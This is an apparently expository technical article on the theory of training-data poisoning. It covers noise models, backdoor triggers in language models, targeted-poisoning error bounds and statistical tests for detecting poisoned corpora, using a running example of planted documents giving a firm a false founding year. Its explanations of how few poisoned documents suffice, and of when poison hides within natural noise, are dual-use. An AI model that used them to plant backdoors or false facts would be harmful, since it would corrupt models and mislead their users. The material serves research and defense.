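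If a fast learning program must work for every distribution of inputs, malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent. Anything learnable under malicious noise is also learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, although the error may rise by about that rate. But if the program only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some problems are learnable by a fast program despite malicious noise, but no fast program can learn them to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise that is 1,000 times rarer.

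The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions, meaning that their output stays the same if someone adds an input once with each label. Adding a copy of a correctly labeled example with the wrong label then has the same effect as deleting the original. Imitating one nasty replacement takes two malicious examples, one to cancel the original and one to insert something new. Against such learners, an attacker who can only publish pages may therefore be nearly as powerful as one who can also delete them.

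### A small average error can hide a complete failure

All of these guarantees limit the average error in terms of δ, the fraction of bad data, which is just under one in a million in the example corpus. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) derives the best achievable error for classifiers. Under nasty noise, it is 2δ for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input and 1.5δ for one that may randomize its answers. No such theorem covers large language models, but if the 2δ limit applied to one, its error would be about 0.0002%, which sounds very safe.

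The proof that a consistent classifier can't guarantee an error below 2δ puts all of the error on a single input. It uses two rules that agree on every input except one, which makes up 2δ of the data. The adversary changes half of that input's labels, so "yes" and "no" are equally common whichever rule is true. The classifier must choose one answer, and if it chooses wrong, it misclassifies that input every time, though its average error is only 2δ.

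The same could happen with the firm's founding year. If one in two million questions (0.00005%) is about it, a model could get every such question wrong and still be well within an average error of 0.0002%.

Kearns and Li accept this consequence, noting that a learner can ignore extremely rare examples because they contribute negligible error. That is reasonable when examples are rare by chance, but a targeted attacker picks a rare case on purpose. Bounding the harm to a chosen input requires a separate theory, in which the adversary knows the test input in advance.

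How much poison can change a language model's output depends on the input. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would give each possible next token the frequency with which that token follows the same preceding text. Poison can change this frequency by at most its share of the documents containing that text. That share is 5% for the firm's name and 100% for a trigger found only in poisoned documents. Clean inputs never contain such a trigger, so the backdoor does not increase the average error on them, whatever it makes the model do.

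## Why scattered errors cancel and coordinated ones do not

Honest mistakes outnumber the 250 planted documents in the example corpus by thousands to one. Models trained on such text still get most things right, yet Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred planted documents can install a backdoor. The effect of errors on a model depends less on how common they are overall than on whether they are consistent with each other and how much clean text contradicts them.

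### Random text does little harm

Ru and colleagues trained small models on partly random text, using the GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the damage by each model's loss on clean text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. It rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the training text was random, and by about 1% when 20% was. Some of that increase came from the noise using up training time, since the gap shrank when they compared models that had trained on the same amount of clean text.

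Ru and colleagues explain that gibberish and clean text almost never share a context. Random tokens almost never form the phrase "The capital of France is", so training on them doesn't give the model a competing answer to "Paris". They state this as an assumption that the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no sequence can come from both.

A model has limited capacity, so it might still sacrifice some accuracy on clean text to predict the noise better. Suppose it typically gives the right token a probability of p in clean text and r in noise, and that giving up a small amount x of the first gains it x/k of the second. The loss on clean text rises by about x/p and the loss on noise falls by about x/(kr). With a fraction ε of noise, the trade makes the overall training loss worse as long as

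(1 − ε)/p > ε/(kr), or equivalently ε < kr/(p + kr)

Below this threshold, the best model for the noisy corpus is also the best for the clean one. Ru and colleagues show that k is at least of the order of 1/r, so the threshold does not fall to zero when the noise is very hard to predict. The same argument may explain why a model can learn English and French together, since each language is mostly "noise" to the other.

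The theory also predicts that more learnable noise should raise the loss less. To test this, they replaced the uniformly random tokens with tokens from a narrow bell curve, and the loss on clean text was lower. They then attached simple classifiers to the trained models and tested them on four tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 69.8% for the one trained on bell-curve noise. Uniform noise made almost no difference, even at 20%. The drop from bell-curve noise disappeared when they used a small neural network as the classifier, so the effect is modest, but it shows that a model with a good loss can still do worse on some tasks.

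These experiments used small models and artificial noise, and the disjointness assumption fits only some of the errors in web text. It holds for a page of scrambled characters but not for a false founding year, because "the firm opened in" comes before both right and wrong years. It also holds for a backdoor trigger that occurs nowhere else. But the response planted with a trigger can be perfectly predictable, whereas random tokens have no pattern to learn, and the models' loss on them fell very slowly.

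### How average quality falls as poison grows

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage from poison that contains a pattern. In their planted conversations, the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was either random characters or French text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training schedule.

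They measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison fraction:

Δ ≈ C × δᵃ

If the exponent a is 1, halving the poison halves the damage, and if a is 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed during training. They started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

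Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent is surprising. If the loss depends smoothly on the model's parameters and on δ, the damage should grow as δ². The argument is short for a model with a single parameter θ. Training on the poisoned corpus minimises

(1 − δ) × L(θ) + δ × M(θ)

where L is the loss on clean text and M the loss on poison. Let θ₀ be the best value for clean text, where the slope of L is zero. Near θ₀, the slope of L is about h(θ − θ₀), where h is its curvature, and the slope of M is about some constant g. At the new minimum the combined slope is zero, so for small δ

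h(θ − θ₀) + δg ≈ 0, which gives θ − θ₀ ≈ −δg/h

The parameter therefore moves in proportion to δ. But θ₀ is at the bottom of a valley in the clean loss, where a small step costs an amount proportional to the square of its length:

rise in clean loss ≈ ½ × h × (δg/h)² = δ²g²/(2h)

With many parameters, g becomes a vector and h a matrix, but the power of δ is still 2.

The proof assumes that training reaches a true minimum and that the test loss is also flat there. If training stops early, a term proportional to δ can appear as well. A smooth loss still gives only whole-number powers, so a true exponent of, say, 1.3 would need another cause. The fitted exponents are weaker evidence for such a cause than they look, because a mixture of δ and δ² can resemble a power between 1 and 2 over a limited range of δ.

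The cause that Halder and colleagues propose is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose a learning method limits the influence of any example to a cutoff T. A higher cutoff loses less of the information in rare clean examples, so that error shrinks as T^(−β). It also gives the poison more influence, so that error grows as δ × T^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data. The two errors balance when T is proportional to δ^(−1/(β+γ)). The loss grows with the square of the error, which gives

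a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, a is 4/3 when β = 2 and γ = 1. As the tail gets thinner, β grows and a returns to 2. They suggest that the length of training acts as the cutoff in a language model, because some directions in parameter space take far longer to learn than others. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model, but describe the link to pretraining as a hypothesis.

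A simplified model with an exact solution shows why the amount of competing clean data matters. Each example in it informs just one of many parameters. Clean examples dilute the poison when every parameter has plenty of them, but when each has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh them and severely damage the parameter it reaches. For one setting of the tail, the average damage is proportional to the poison fraction, δ, when clean data is plentiful and to √δ when it is scarce. If δ is one in a million, those values are a millionth and a thousandth, before multiplying by constants.

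All these results concern average quality on clean text. Halder and colleagues did not measure how often the trigger worked, and they used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do because they wanted to see overall degradation.

### Errors that agree

During training, each document pushes the model's parameters in the direction that makes its own text more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that every error pushes equally hard. If 840 errors push in independent random directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined push is only about √840, or 29, times as large as a single one. The combined push of 250 planted documents is 250 times as large as a single one if they all push in the same direction.

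The contrast is much sharper across a whole corpus. The example corpus has about 4.7 million documents with factual errors, so their random pushes would add up to about 2,200 times a single push. In a model with a billion parameters, that total would be spread over a billion independent directions, and only about 0.07 of a single push would fall along the direction of the poison. Real errors are less random than this, since many share vocabulary and subject matter, but the calculation shows how poison in a millionth of the corpus can matter when errors in a percent or more of it do not.

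The same pattern holds for answers to a single question. Of the 5,000 documents that mention the firm, about 840 had an honest error in the founding year, based on the error rate for history, and 250 had the planted year. If the honest errors were spread evenly over 30 wrong years, each of those years would appear in 28 documents. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the true year a probability of 78%, the planted year 5% and each of the other wrong years about 0.6%. The planted year would be the most likely wrong answer, but still much less likely than the true year.

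Honest mistakes also cluster. If a little under half of them were off by one year, as with the numerical contradictions in Wikipedia, the years just before and after the correct one would each appear in about 200 documents, nearly as many as would contain the planted year.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared scattered errors with consistent ones. The training text gave each of 5,000 mathematical problems one correct solution and one wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other all errors in the same type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then compared the probability the model gave the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give each of these 50% of their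 total.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors. With the consistent false rule, it was 48.8%, or 49.3% when both solutions had the same length. Three smaller models did not favor the correct solution in either case. In a related experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was between 54% and 57% for random errors and within one percentage point of 50% for consistent ones.

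The preference for truth is therefore small even when the errors are random. Scattering the errors has a larger effect on what a model writes, because the correct answer only has to be more likely than each individual wrong answer. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones.

When errors agree, their share of the data matters a great deal. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. An attacker who supplies 5% of the text about a firm is far from such a majority.

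Consistency explains only part of the effect. One of Krestnikov's consistent rules corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and the largest model trained on it gave the correct answer 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules take more information to describe. Later experiments suggested that the rejection depends instead on whether the model can predict which error will appear. These experiments all used artificial mathematics, and a test on Wikipedia text supports only the result for consistent errors. When Krestnikov swapped names throughout half of the training text, so that "France" always became "Japan", models preferred the true version of a paragraph slightly less than half the time.

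Natural errors can be just as consistent as planted ones, for example when people copy a myth or newspapers reprint the same agency story. Krestnikov points to TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which language models repeated falsehoods common among people.

### Why a model has to learn from rare examples

Training a model to ignore anything it sees only once or twice might protect it from both lone mistakes and small attacks, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to expect that it would also make the model less accurate. In many natural datasets, a few kinds of example are very common and many others are each rare. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, includes many species, poses and backgrounds that appear only once or twice.

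A dataset of n examples may contain only one example of a particular kind. Learning from it will help if that kind makes up about 1/n of all data, because more examples will turn up later, but will bring almost no benefit if it is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise the outliers too to avoid missing the useful examples. In Feldman's definition, a model memorises an example if it gives the example its recorded label after training on it, but would be unlikely to do so if that example were missing from the training data.

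The cost of not memorising follows from a bound on the learner's expected error:

error ≥ best possible error + c × (expected number of one-off examples the learner fails to fit)

The constant c depends on how the frequencies are distributed, and is large when many kinds of example have frequencies near 1/n. In Feldman's illustration there are 50,000 kinds of example, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The learner sees 50,000 examples, and about 17% of these examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fitted none of that 17% would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate. The best possible rate is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

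Wrong labels follow the same logic. If an example has many similar neighbours, a learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. For an example with no such neighbours, the recorded label is the best guess available, provided that labels are right more often than not. The overview *SoK* (2023) concludes from this that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. An attacker's false claim is therefore more likely to be learned if it concerns an obscure firm than a famous one, because it is useful for a model to learn from the only page on a subject.

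Feldman's theorem, which is about classifiers, assumes that a learner can't infer the labels of many rare examples from the rest of the data, and that examples of the same kind share a label. Some practical evidence supports the theorem. Differentially private training, which strictly limits the influence of any one example, reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on a simple set of handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of house numbers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory empirically on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts such work as support, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples are also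 useful in new combinations, which would make ignoring them more harmful.

### Spare capacity for a backdoor

Unlike a rare bird, a trigger may never occur in clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a classifier has the capacity to learn such a trigger without changing its behaviour on clean inputs. In their model, the attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change the correct label, and gives them the other label.

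A spam filter might score an email by adding up a weight for every word in it. If a word never appears in the unpoisoned training emails, the filter can give it any weight and still classify all of those emails correctly. An attacker can therefore set that weight by adding the word to spam emails and labeling them "not spam" in the training data.

Manoj and Blum call this spare room memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which a family of classifiers can assign arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. They prove that the kind of backdoor attack they define is possible if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that carry an allowed trigger, and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions whose clean data occupies only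 s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. The capacity can be zero when clean data covers the whole input space. No text corpus comes close to this, since each contains only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack is of the order of

(V + log(1/q))/e

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, q is the permitted chance that the attack fails altogether, and e is the share of triggered inputs on which it may fail. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. The attacker therefore needs a certain count of poisoned examples, however small a fraction of the data they become. Souly and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models, but the formula can't predict their count of 250. V is enormous for a large neural network, so the bound is far too loose.

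Manoj and Blum also relate two tasks for a defender, filtering and robust generalization. Filtering means deleting enough poison that ordinary robust training works on the remaining data. Robust generalization means producing a classifier that no allowed trigger can fool. They prove that a method for either task gives a method for the other that tolerates less poison. A filtering method can be used to produce a robust classifier when poison makes up at most a third of the data. The reverse works up to a sixth, and requires a learning method that can tolerate twice the actual fraction of poison. Intuitively, a classifier that resists the trigger will disagree with the false labels, which shows the defender which examples to delete.

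The filter doesn't have to find every poisoned example, and it is allowed to delete a few clean ones. The defender must also know in advance what kinds of trigger are possible and be able to find the classifier that does best against all of them, which may take an impractical amount of computing. The results cover only two-way classification by a learner that picks the rule that best fits its training data.

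Manoj and Blum also assume that the clean data is realizable, meaning that some rule in the family fits all of it. No sensible rule fits all of a corpus with several percent natural noise. A filter that deleted every example in conflict with a good classifier would therefore delete accidental errors along with the poison, as well as some of the correct but unusual examples that a model needs to handle rare cases.

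## Targeted poisoning when the clean data are already noisy

The web text used to train models contains mistakes even before an attacker poisons it. For classifiers with two labels, learning theorists have worked out how much such mistakes can help an attacker who wants to change a single prediction. In the worst case they help a great deal, mainly on questions where the evidence in the unpoisoned data is close to evenly split.

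### The rules of the game

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, gave this kind of attack a precise definition. Later papers describe it as a game:

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over labelled examples.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one test example from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees all of them, including the test example and its correct label, and changes up to a fraction δ of the training examples.
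4. The learner trains on the altered examples without knowing which input the attacker is after.
5. The attacker wins if the learner gives the test input the wrong label.

Because of step 1, the results must hold for every distribution, so they are worst-case guarantees. In step 3, the attacker can replace examples, as in nasty noise. Gao and colleagues also define weaker attackers who can only add examples, remove them or change their labels. Someone who publishes web pages can only add examples.

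The learner's error in this game is the share of test inputs on which the attacker would win. A low error means few inputs are vulnerable, but it doesn't protect a firm that an attacker targets because it is one of them.

Gao and colleagues proved that anything learnable without an attacker remains learnable with one, provided the poisoned fraction shrinks to zero as the training set grows. A fixed 250 poisoned documents in a growing corpus would meet this condition. Their proof does not give the lowest achievable error for a particular fraction, such as one in a million.

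That error depends on the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. A family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them "yes" or "no", some rule in the family produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. For example, rules that label every number above some cutoff "yes" and all others "no" have d = 1. They can give any single number either label, but none of them labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no". Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have d = 3. When a family shatters d inputs, the labels of all but one of them reveal nothing about the last.

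### Clean data leaves only rare inputs exposed

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) found in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the best achievable error is on the order of dδ when some rule fits the clean data perfectly.

The proof that no learner can do better uses a difficult distribution. One input makes up nearly all of the data, and d − 1 others each make up a fraction δ/2. If δ is one in a million and there are 260 million examples, each rare input appears about 130 times and the attacker can change 260 examples, which is enough to relabel every copy of the targeted input. The learner then has no usable evidence about that input, and the other inputs don't help because their labels are unrelated. The rare inputs together make up about dδ/2 of the data, so the error is of that order.

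To prove that a learner can achieve this error, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set into about 7δn blocks, train a classifier on each block and let the classifiers vote. An attacker who can make δn changes can affect only about one block in seven. Several certified defences also use this kind of voting.

An attack on clean data works by outnumbering the honest copies of an input, so common inputs are safe. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each making up 1% of the data, and every honest label is right. Each input then appears 2.6 million times, so 260 false labels will not mislead a learner that picks the majority label.

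### Noisy data and the square root

Agnostic learning does not assume that some rule in the family fits the data perfectly. The labels may contain mistakes, or the truth may be too complicated for any rule in the family to capture. Since even the best rule makes errors, theorists measure excess error, the learner's error under attack minus the error of the best rule.

Hanneke and colleagues mention that noise can be handled crudely by treating it as if the attacker had planted it. The clean-data result then applies to the total contamination, ε + δ. With d = 100 and ε at 1.81%, the measured rate of factual errors in web documents, this gives an error on the order of 100 × 0.0181 = 1.81, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

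Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dδ), up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed a single distribution that forces an error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data does not help if the poisoned fraction stays the same.

| Clean data | Order of the best achievable error | For d = 100 and δ = one in a million | Range from the proofs' constants |
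|---|---|---|---|
| Some rule fits perfectly | dδ | 0.0001 | 0.000003 to 0.0042 |
| No rule need fit | √(dδ), on top of the best rule's error | 0.01 | At least 0.0003; the upper bound is above 1 |

By these formulas, noise makes the attacker about 100 times more effective. However, the two ranges in the last column overlap, so the proven constants do not establish any gap at these values. They would do so only if dδ were below about one in 2.3 million. The simplest case shows the effect of noise without relying on the constants.

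### The poisoned coin

Hanneke and colleagues introduced the coin problem, in which the learner sees n tosses of a coin and has to predict one more. The coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, called its bias. The attacker knows how the extra toss came out and can change a fraction δ of the others. Each toss is like a page that answers the same yes-or-no question, and p is like the share of honest pages that answer "yes".

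If p is 0 or 1, all the honest pages agree. The attacker cannot win without changing about half of them, so the error is zero.

The attacker does better when p is near one half. Without an attack, the learner should predict heads if p is above one half and tails if it is below. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing unaltered tosses of a coin with bias p. When δ is one in a million, √δ is 0.001, and Chornomaz and colleagues' argument runs like this:

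1. Take a coin with p = 0.501. Predicting heads gives an error of 0.499, and predicting tails gives 0.501. A learner that predicts heads less than three-quarters of the time has an excess error of more than 0.0005 before anyone attacks.
2. The same is true of tails at p = 0.499. A learner that avoids both losses must therefore have F(0.499) at or below 1/4 and F(0.501) at or above 3/4.
3. So F rises by at least 1/2 between 0.499 and 0.501. Divide that interval into 1,000 steps, each 2δ wide. F must rise by at least 0.0005 in one of them.
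4. The attacker picks a coin whose bias, p*, is in the middle of that step. If the extra toss is heads, they turn some heads into tails until the sample looks like tosses of a coin with bias p* − δ. If it is tails, they make the sample look like p* + δ.
5. The learner is now less likely to predict heads when the answer is heads, and more likely to when it is tails. Its excess error is at least half of 0.0005, or 0.00025.

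Every learner therefore has an excess error of at least about √δ/4 on some coin. The bound needs a small correction because the number of tosses the attacker has to change varies by chance.

The square root comes from a trade-off in how sharply the learner switches from predicting tails to predicting heads. Suppose it switches gradually, over a range of biases of width w. For coins in that range, it often predicts the less likely side, which raises its error rate by about w. A shift of δ changes its prediction with a probability of about δ/w. The sum of these two terms, w + δ/w, is smallest when w = √δ.

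A learner can get close to this optimum by drawing a random subsample of about 1/δ tosses and predicting whichever side is more common in it. In the example, it would draw a million tosses, and on average one of them would be poisoned. The number of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 500,000 by about 500, so the chance that one changed toss decides the majority is about 0.0008.

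### Many coins and one budget

For a family of rules with VC dimension d, the learning problem can consist of d separate coins, one for each input in a set that the family shatters. Each training example is a toss of a randomly chosen coin, so each coin gets about n/d tosses. The attacker knows which coin will be tested and uses all δn changes on it. These make up a fraction dδ of that coin's tosses, so replacing δ with dδ in the single-coin result gives √(dδ). With 100 coins and 260 million tosses, 260 changes affect one in a million tosses overall but one in 10,000 of the target coin's tosses.

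If the coins' biases followed a pattern, the learner might get around this by using the untouched coins to infer something about the target. Chornomaz and colleagues prevent this by drawing each bias independently at random, mostly from values near one half.

The planted documents are concentrated in the same way in the example of the firm's founding year, where they make up 5% of the documents that mention the firm. If the corpus were divided into 52,000 subjects, each with 5,000 documents and one yes-or-no question, dδ would be 5% and its square root about 22%.

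For general families of rules, Chornomaz and colleagues use a method from differential privacy. The learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−t × the rule's training error). Changing a fraction δ of the data changes any rule's training error by at most δ, and its probability by a factor of at most e^(2tδ). Increasing t favours the most accurate rules more strongly but makes the choice easier to influence.

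### Learners that make no random choices

A deterministic learner always produces the same rule from the same training data. Without the noise-free assumption, such learners can fail badly. The main-text theorem in Hanneke and colleagues' paper gives an error of at least twice the best rule's, plus a term that grows with the attacker's budget. Chornomaz and colleagues, however, describe the same result as driving the error close to 1.

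Both descriptions are correct. The appendix of the earlier paper proves that the attacker wins with probability 1 minus a term of order 1/n, on a coin that the best predictor gets wrong at most half the time. This result is stronger than the theorem and implies it, because an error close to 1 is at least about twice the best predictor's error.

The proof starts from the fact that F(p) changes continuously with p. It must be 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, or the learner would be wrong about a coin that always lands the same way. It therefore equals one half at some bias in between, and the attacker chooses a coin with that bias. An inequality proved by Michel Talagrand then shows that nearly every sample is a few changes away from one that produces the opposite prediction. With 10,000 tosses, 250 changes are enough at least 99.6% of the time. If the learner predicts the majority outcome, the attacker's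 coin is fair. The number of heads then typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so 250 changes easily overturn the result.

The attacker needs somewhat more than √n changes. For 260 million tosses, √n is about 16,000, so 250 changes would rarely matter. For the few thousand pages on a single subject, √n is less than 100.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that some deterministic learner keeps its error below a constant times the best rule's error, plus a constant times dδ. This bound is useful when the best rule is rarely wrong, but it guarantees nothing when the evidence is evenly split.

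Randomness helps even if the attacker can see the learner's random choices before altering the data. Suppose the coin's bias is already fixed when the learner picks its switching point at random between 0.499 and 0.501. A shift of δ matters only if the bias is within δ of that point, and the chance of this is about 0.001. The order is crucial, because an attacker who could see the switching point and then search millions of questions for a suitable one might well find it.

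A language model that always outputs its most likely token switches to the poisoned answer as abruptly as a majority vote would. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities switches gradually, so a little poison changes its answers only a little, but it also gives more wrong answers even without an attack.

### How close the evidence has to be

Suppose a learner reports whichever founding year is most common among the documents that mention the firm. If all 4,750 clean documents give the correct year, the attacker must plant 4,751 documents with the same false year to make the learner report it.

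At the contradiction rate for history, about 840 of the honest documents are wrong and 3,910 are right. If all 840 give the year that the attacker wants, the attacker needs only 3,071 documents. Each of these mistakes saves the attacker two documents, because there is one fewer document with the true year and one more with the false year. If the mistakes are spread evenly over 30 years, including the attacker's, the attacker needs about 3,883. Noise at this rate reduces the number of documents the attacker needs, but 250 are still far too few. If every honest document gave either the true year or the attacker's, at least 2,251 of them, or 47.4%, would have to give the attacker's year for 250 poisoned documents to be enough.

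Experiments on image classifiers give some support to the idea that unsettled cases are easier to poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models on clean data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded how often each test image received the right label during training. They then attacked chosen test images by making imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images, without changing the labels. Among pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 images that had been labelled correctly least often, and 47.28% of the time on the 50 that had been labelled correctly most often.

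The difference between the two groups depended on the amount of poison. For pictures of dogs, 1% poison fooled the model on nearly every image in both groups. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 66.2% of attempts in the inconsistent group and 26.3% in the consistent one. The model's confidence at the end of training was a poor predictor of whether the attack would succeed. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues picked pictures of planes that the model classified with over 98% confidence by the end of training but had got right only about 92% of the time during training. The attack succeeded on about 90% of attempts against these, compared with 47% for planes the model had got right more than 99% of the time.

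Some of the difference may not be due to poison. In 1,135 of 9,000 pairings of an image with a false label, the clean model already gave the false label. But consistent images were also harder to poison in a further experiment limited to images that the clean models classified correctly at the end of training. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, the attack succeeded 25% of the time on the least consistent images and 65.6% on the most consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting because each class had only 500 training images. These images were also hard for the model to classify for reasons other than contradictory labels, so the experiments test the theory only by analogy.

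### Models with enormous capacity

The theorems are not very informative about a whole language model, because its VC dimension is so large. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved that the simplified version's VC dimension can be at least of the order of the number of parameters times the number of layers. For a billion parameters and 20 layers, the VC dimension, d, would be around 20 billion. With δ at one in a million, dδ would be about 20,000.

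Both dδ and √(dδ) are then far above 1, so neither result guarantees anything. The theoretical difference between clean and noisy data also disappears, because noise gives the attacker an advantage only when dδ is small. But these worst cases rely on distributions made up of vast numbers of unrelated questions. Real text has far more structure, and a model can often check one claim against what it has learned from others.

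Language models also choose among many possible answers, while the coin problem has only two outcomes. If the honest answers are widely scattered, a false year can become the most common answer without being a majority.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that depends on the individual question instead of the model's capacity. Suppose the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to answer a question accurately. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. The attacker in this conjecture can both add and remove examples.

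They proved the conjecture only in special cases. In one, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner has to memorise each one. The lethal dose is then roughly the number of times the input appears in the training set. If the firm's founding year is a fact of this kind, m is of the order of 52,000, because one document in 52,000 mentions the firm. The lethal dose is then around 5,000 documents, about as many as mention the firm. By the same formula, 250 documents would be a lethal dose for a fact that takes about a million randomly chosen documents to learn.

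## Telling whether a corpus has been poisoned

A developer who suspects an attack must decide whether the corpus contains only natural noise or also contains poison. A test for this is useful only if it rarely flags an unpoisoned corpus or passes a poisoned one. The test classifies the corpus as a whole, so the developer does not need to know which documents are poison.

### Counting errors

The simplest test is to count the bad documents and compare the total with what natural noise would produce. As an illustration, let the share of bad documents in the corpus of 260 million be 3.3%, the rate at which Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in the encyclopedia. If each document is bad independently with that probability, the expected number is about 8.6 million, and the standard deviation is

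√(260,000,000 × 0.033 × 0.967) ≈ 2,900

The 250 planted documents raise the count by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so even a developer who knew the background rate exactly would see nothing unusual.

The same 250 documents stand out when bad documents are counted within a single subject. Among 10,000 unpoisoned documents on one subject, about 330 would be bad, with a standard deviation of 18, so 250 more put the count 14 standard deviations too high. The developer can check every subject without knowing which one was targeted. The corpus would divide into 26,000 subjects of this size, and chance alone would push about one of them beyond four standard deviations, but none anywhere near 14.

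This works only if the developer knows the rate. Across the Wikipedia study's range of 1.6% to 5.0%, the subject could have 160 to 500 honest errors. To avoid false alarms at the top of that range, the developer would have to ignore any count below about 540, which is two standard deviations above 500. The developer would then detect the poison at a true rate of 3.3%, where it brings the count to 580, but not at 2.5%, where it brings the count to 500. The attack goes unnoticed whenever the true rate is below about 2.9%.

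The standard deviation of 18 also depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose the 10,000 documents consist of 100 groups of 100 copies, and either all the copies in a group contain the error or none do. The expected number of errors is still 330, but the standard deviation is now 179, so 250 extra errors are only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

The developer can't get a better background rate by measuring it on the suspect documents, because that measurement would include the poison.

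### Why the text alone cannot separate noise from poison

The corpus is a mixture, (1 − ε − δ)P + εN + δQ, of clean text P, natural noise N and poison Q. The last two terms can merge into one:

εN + δQ = (ε + δ)N′, where N′ = (εN + δQ)/(ε + δ)

Because N′ is itself a probability distribution, a corpus with a background rate of ε and a poison fraction of δ has exactly the same distribution as an unpoisoned corpus with a background rate of ε + δ and noise distribution N′. If natural noise can have any distribution, every test will flag both corpora equally often, however much text it examines. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) argues that, for mixtures in general, nobody can tell which way of splitting the mixture is correct without direct knowledge of the other component.

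Some outside knowledge can break the tie. In mixture proportion estimation, a statistician has one sample from a mixture and another from one of its components, and wants to know that component's share. A developer would be in this position after finding some documents from a known attack and wondering how much more of it the corpus contains. Let F be the distribution of the corpus and G the distribution of everything in it except the attack, so that F = (1 − δ)G + δQ. The data reveal only the largest share that Q could have, which Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, write as

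smallest value of F/Q = δ + (1 − δ) × smallest value of G/Q

where the minimum is over everything the attack can produce. Suppose the attack supplies 5% of the documents about a firm and always gives 1987 as the founding year, and 2% of the other documents also give 1987 by mistake. The estimate is then 6.9% instead of 5%, because it counts the honest mistakes as poison.

The estimate is correct only if the smallest value of G/Q is zero, a condition called irreducibility. This holds if the attack sometimes produces something that never appears in other text, such as a trigger nobody else has typed. A plausible wrong year does not meet the condition. Zhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the search for nuclear material, where natural background radiation can cover every energy the source emits and varies from place to place.

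Knowing how many documents are poisoned in one part of the corpus can be enough to work out the total. Suppose 200 documents contain a certain sentence, and investigators trace them and establish that 100 are poisoned. If the sentence appears in 40% of the attack's documents, the corpus must contain 100/0.4, or 250, poisoned documents.

A developer might instead have a trusted reference, a collection that shows what honest text looks like, mistakes included. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, study a known background mixed with something unknown. Here the data reveal the smallest share that the unknown part could have. Suppose the firm's founding year is distributed like this:

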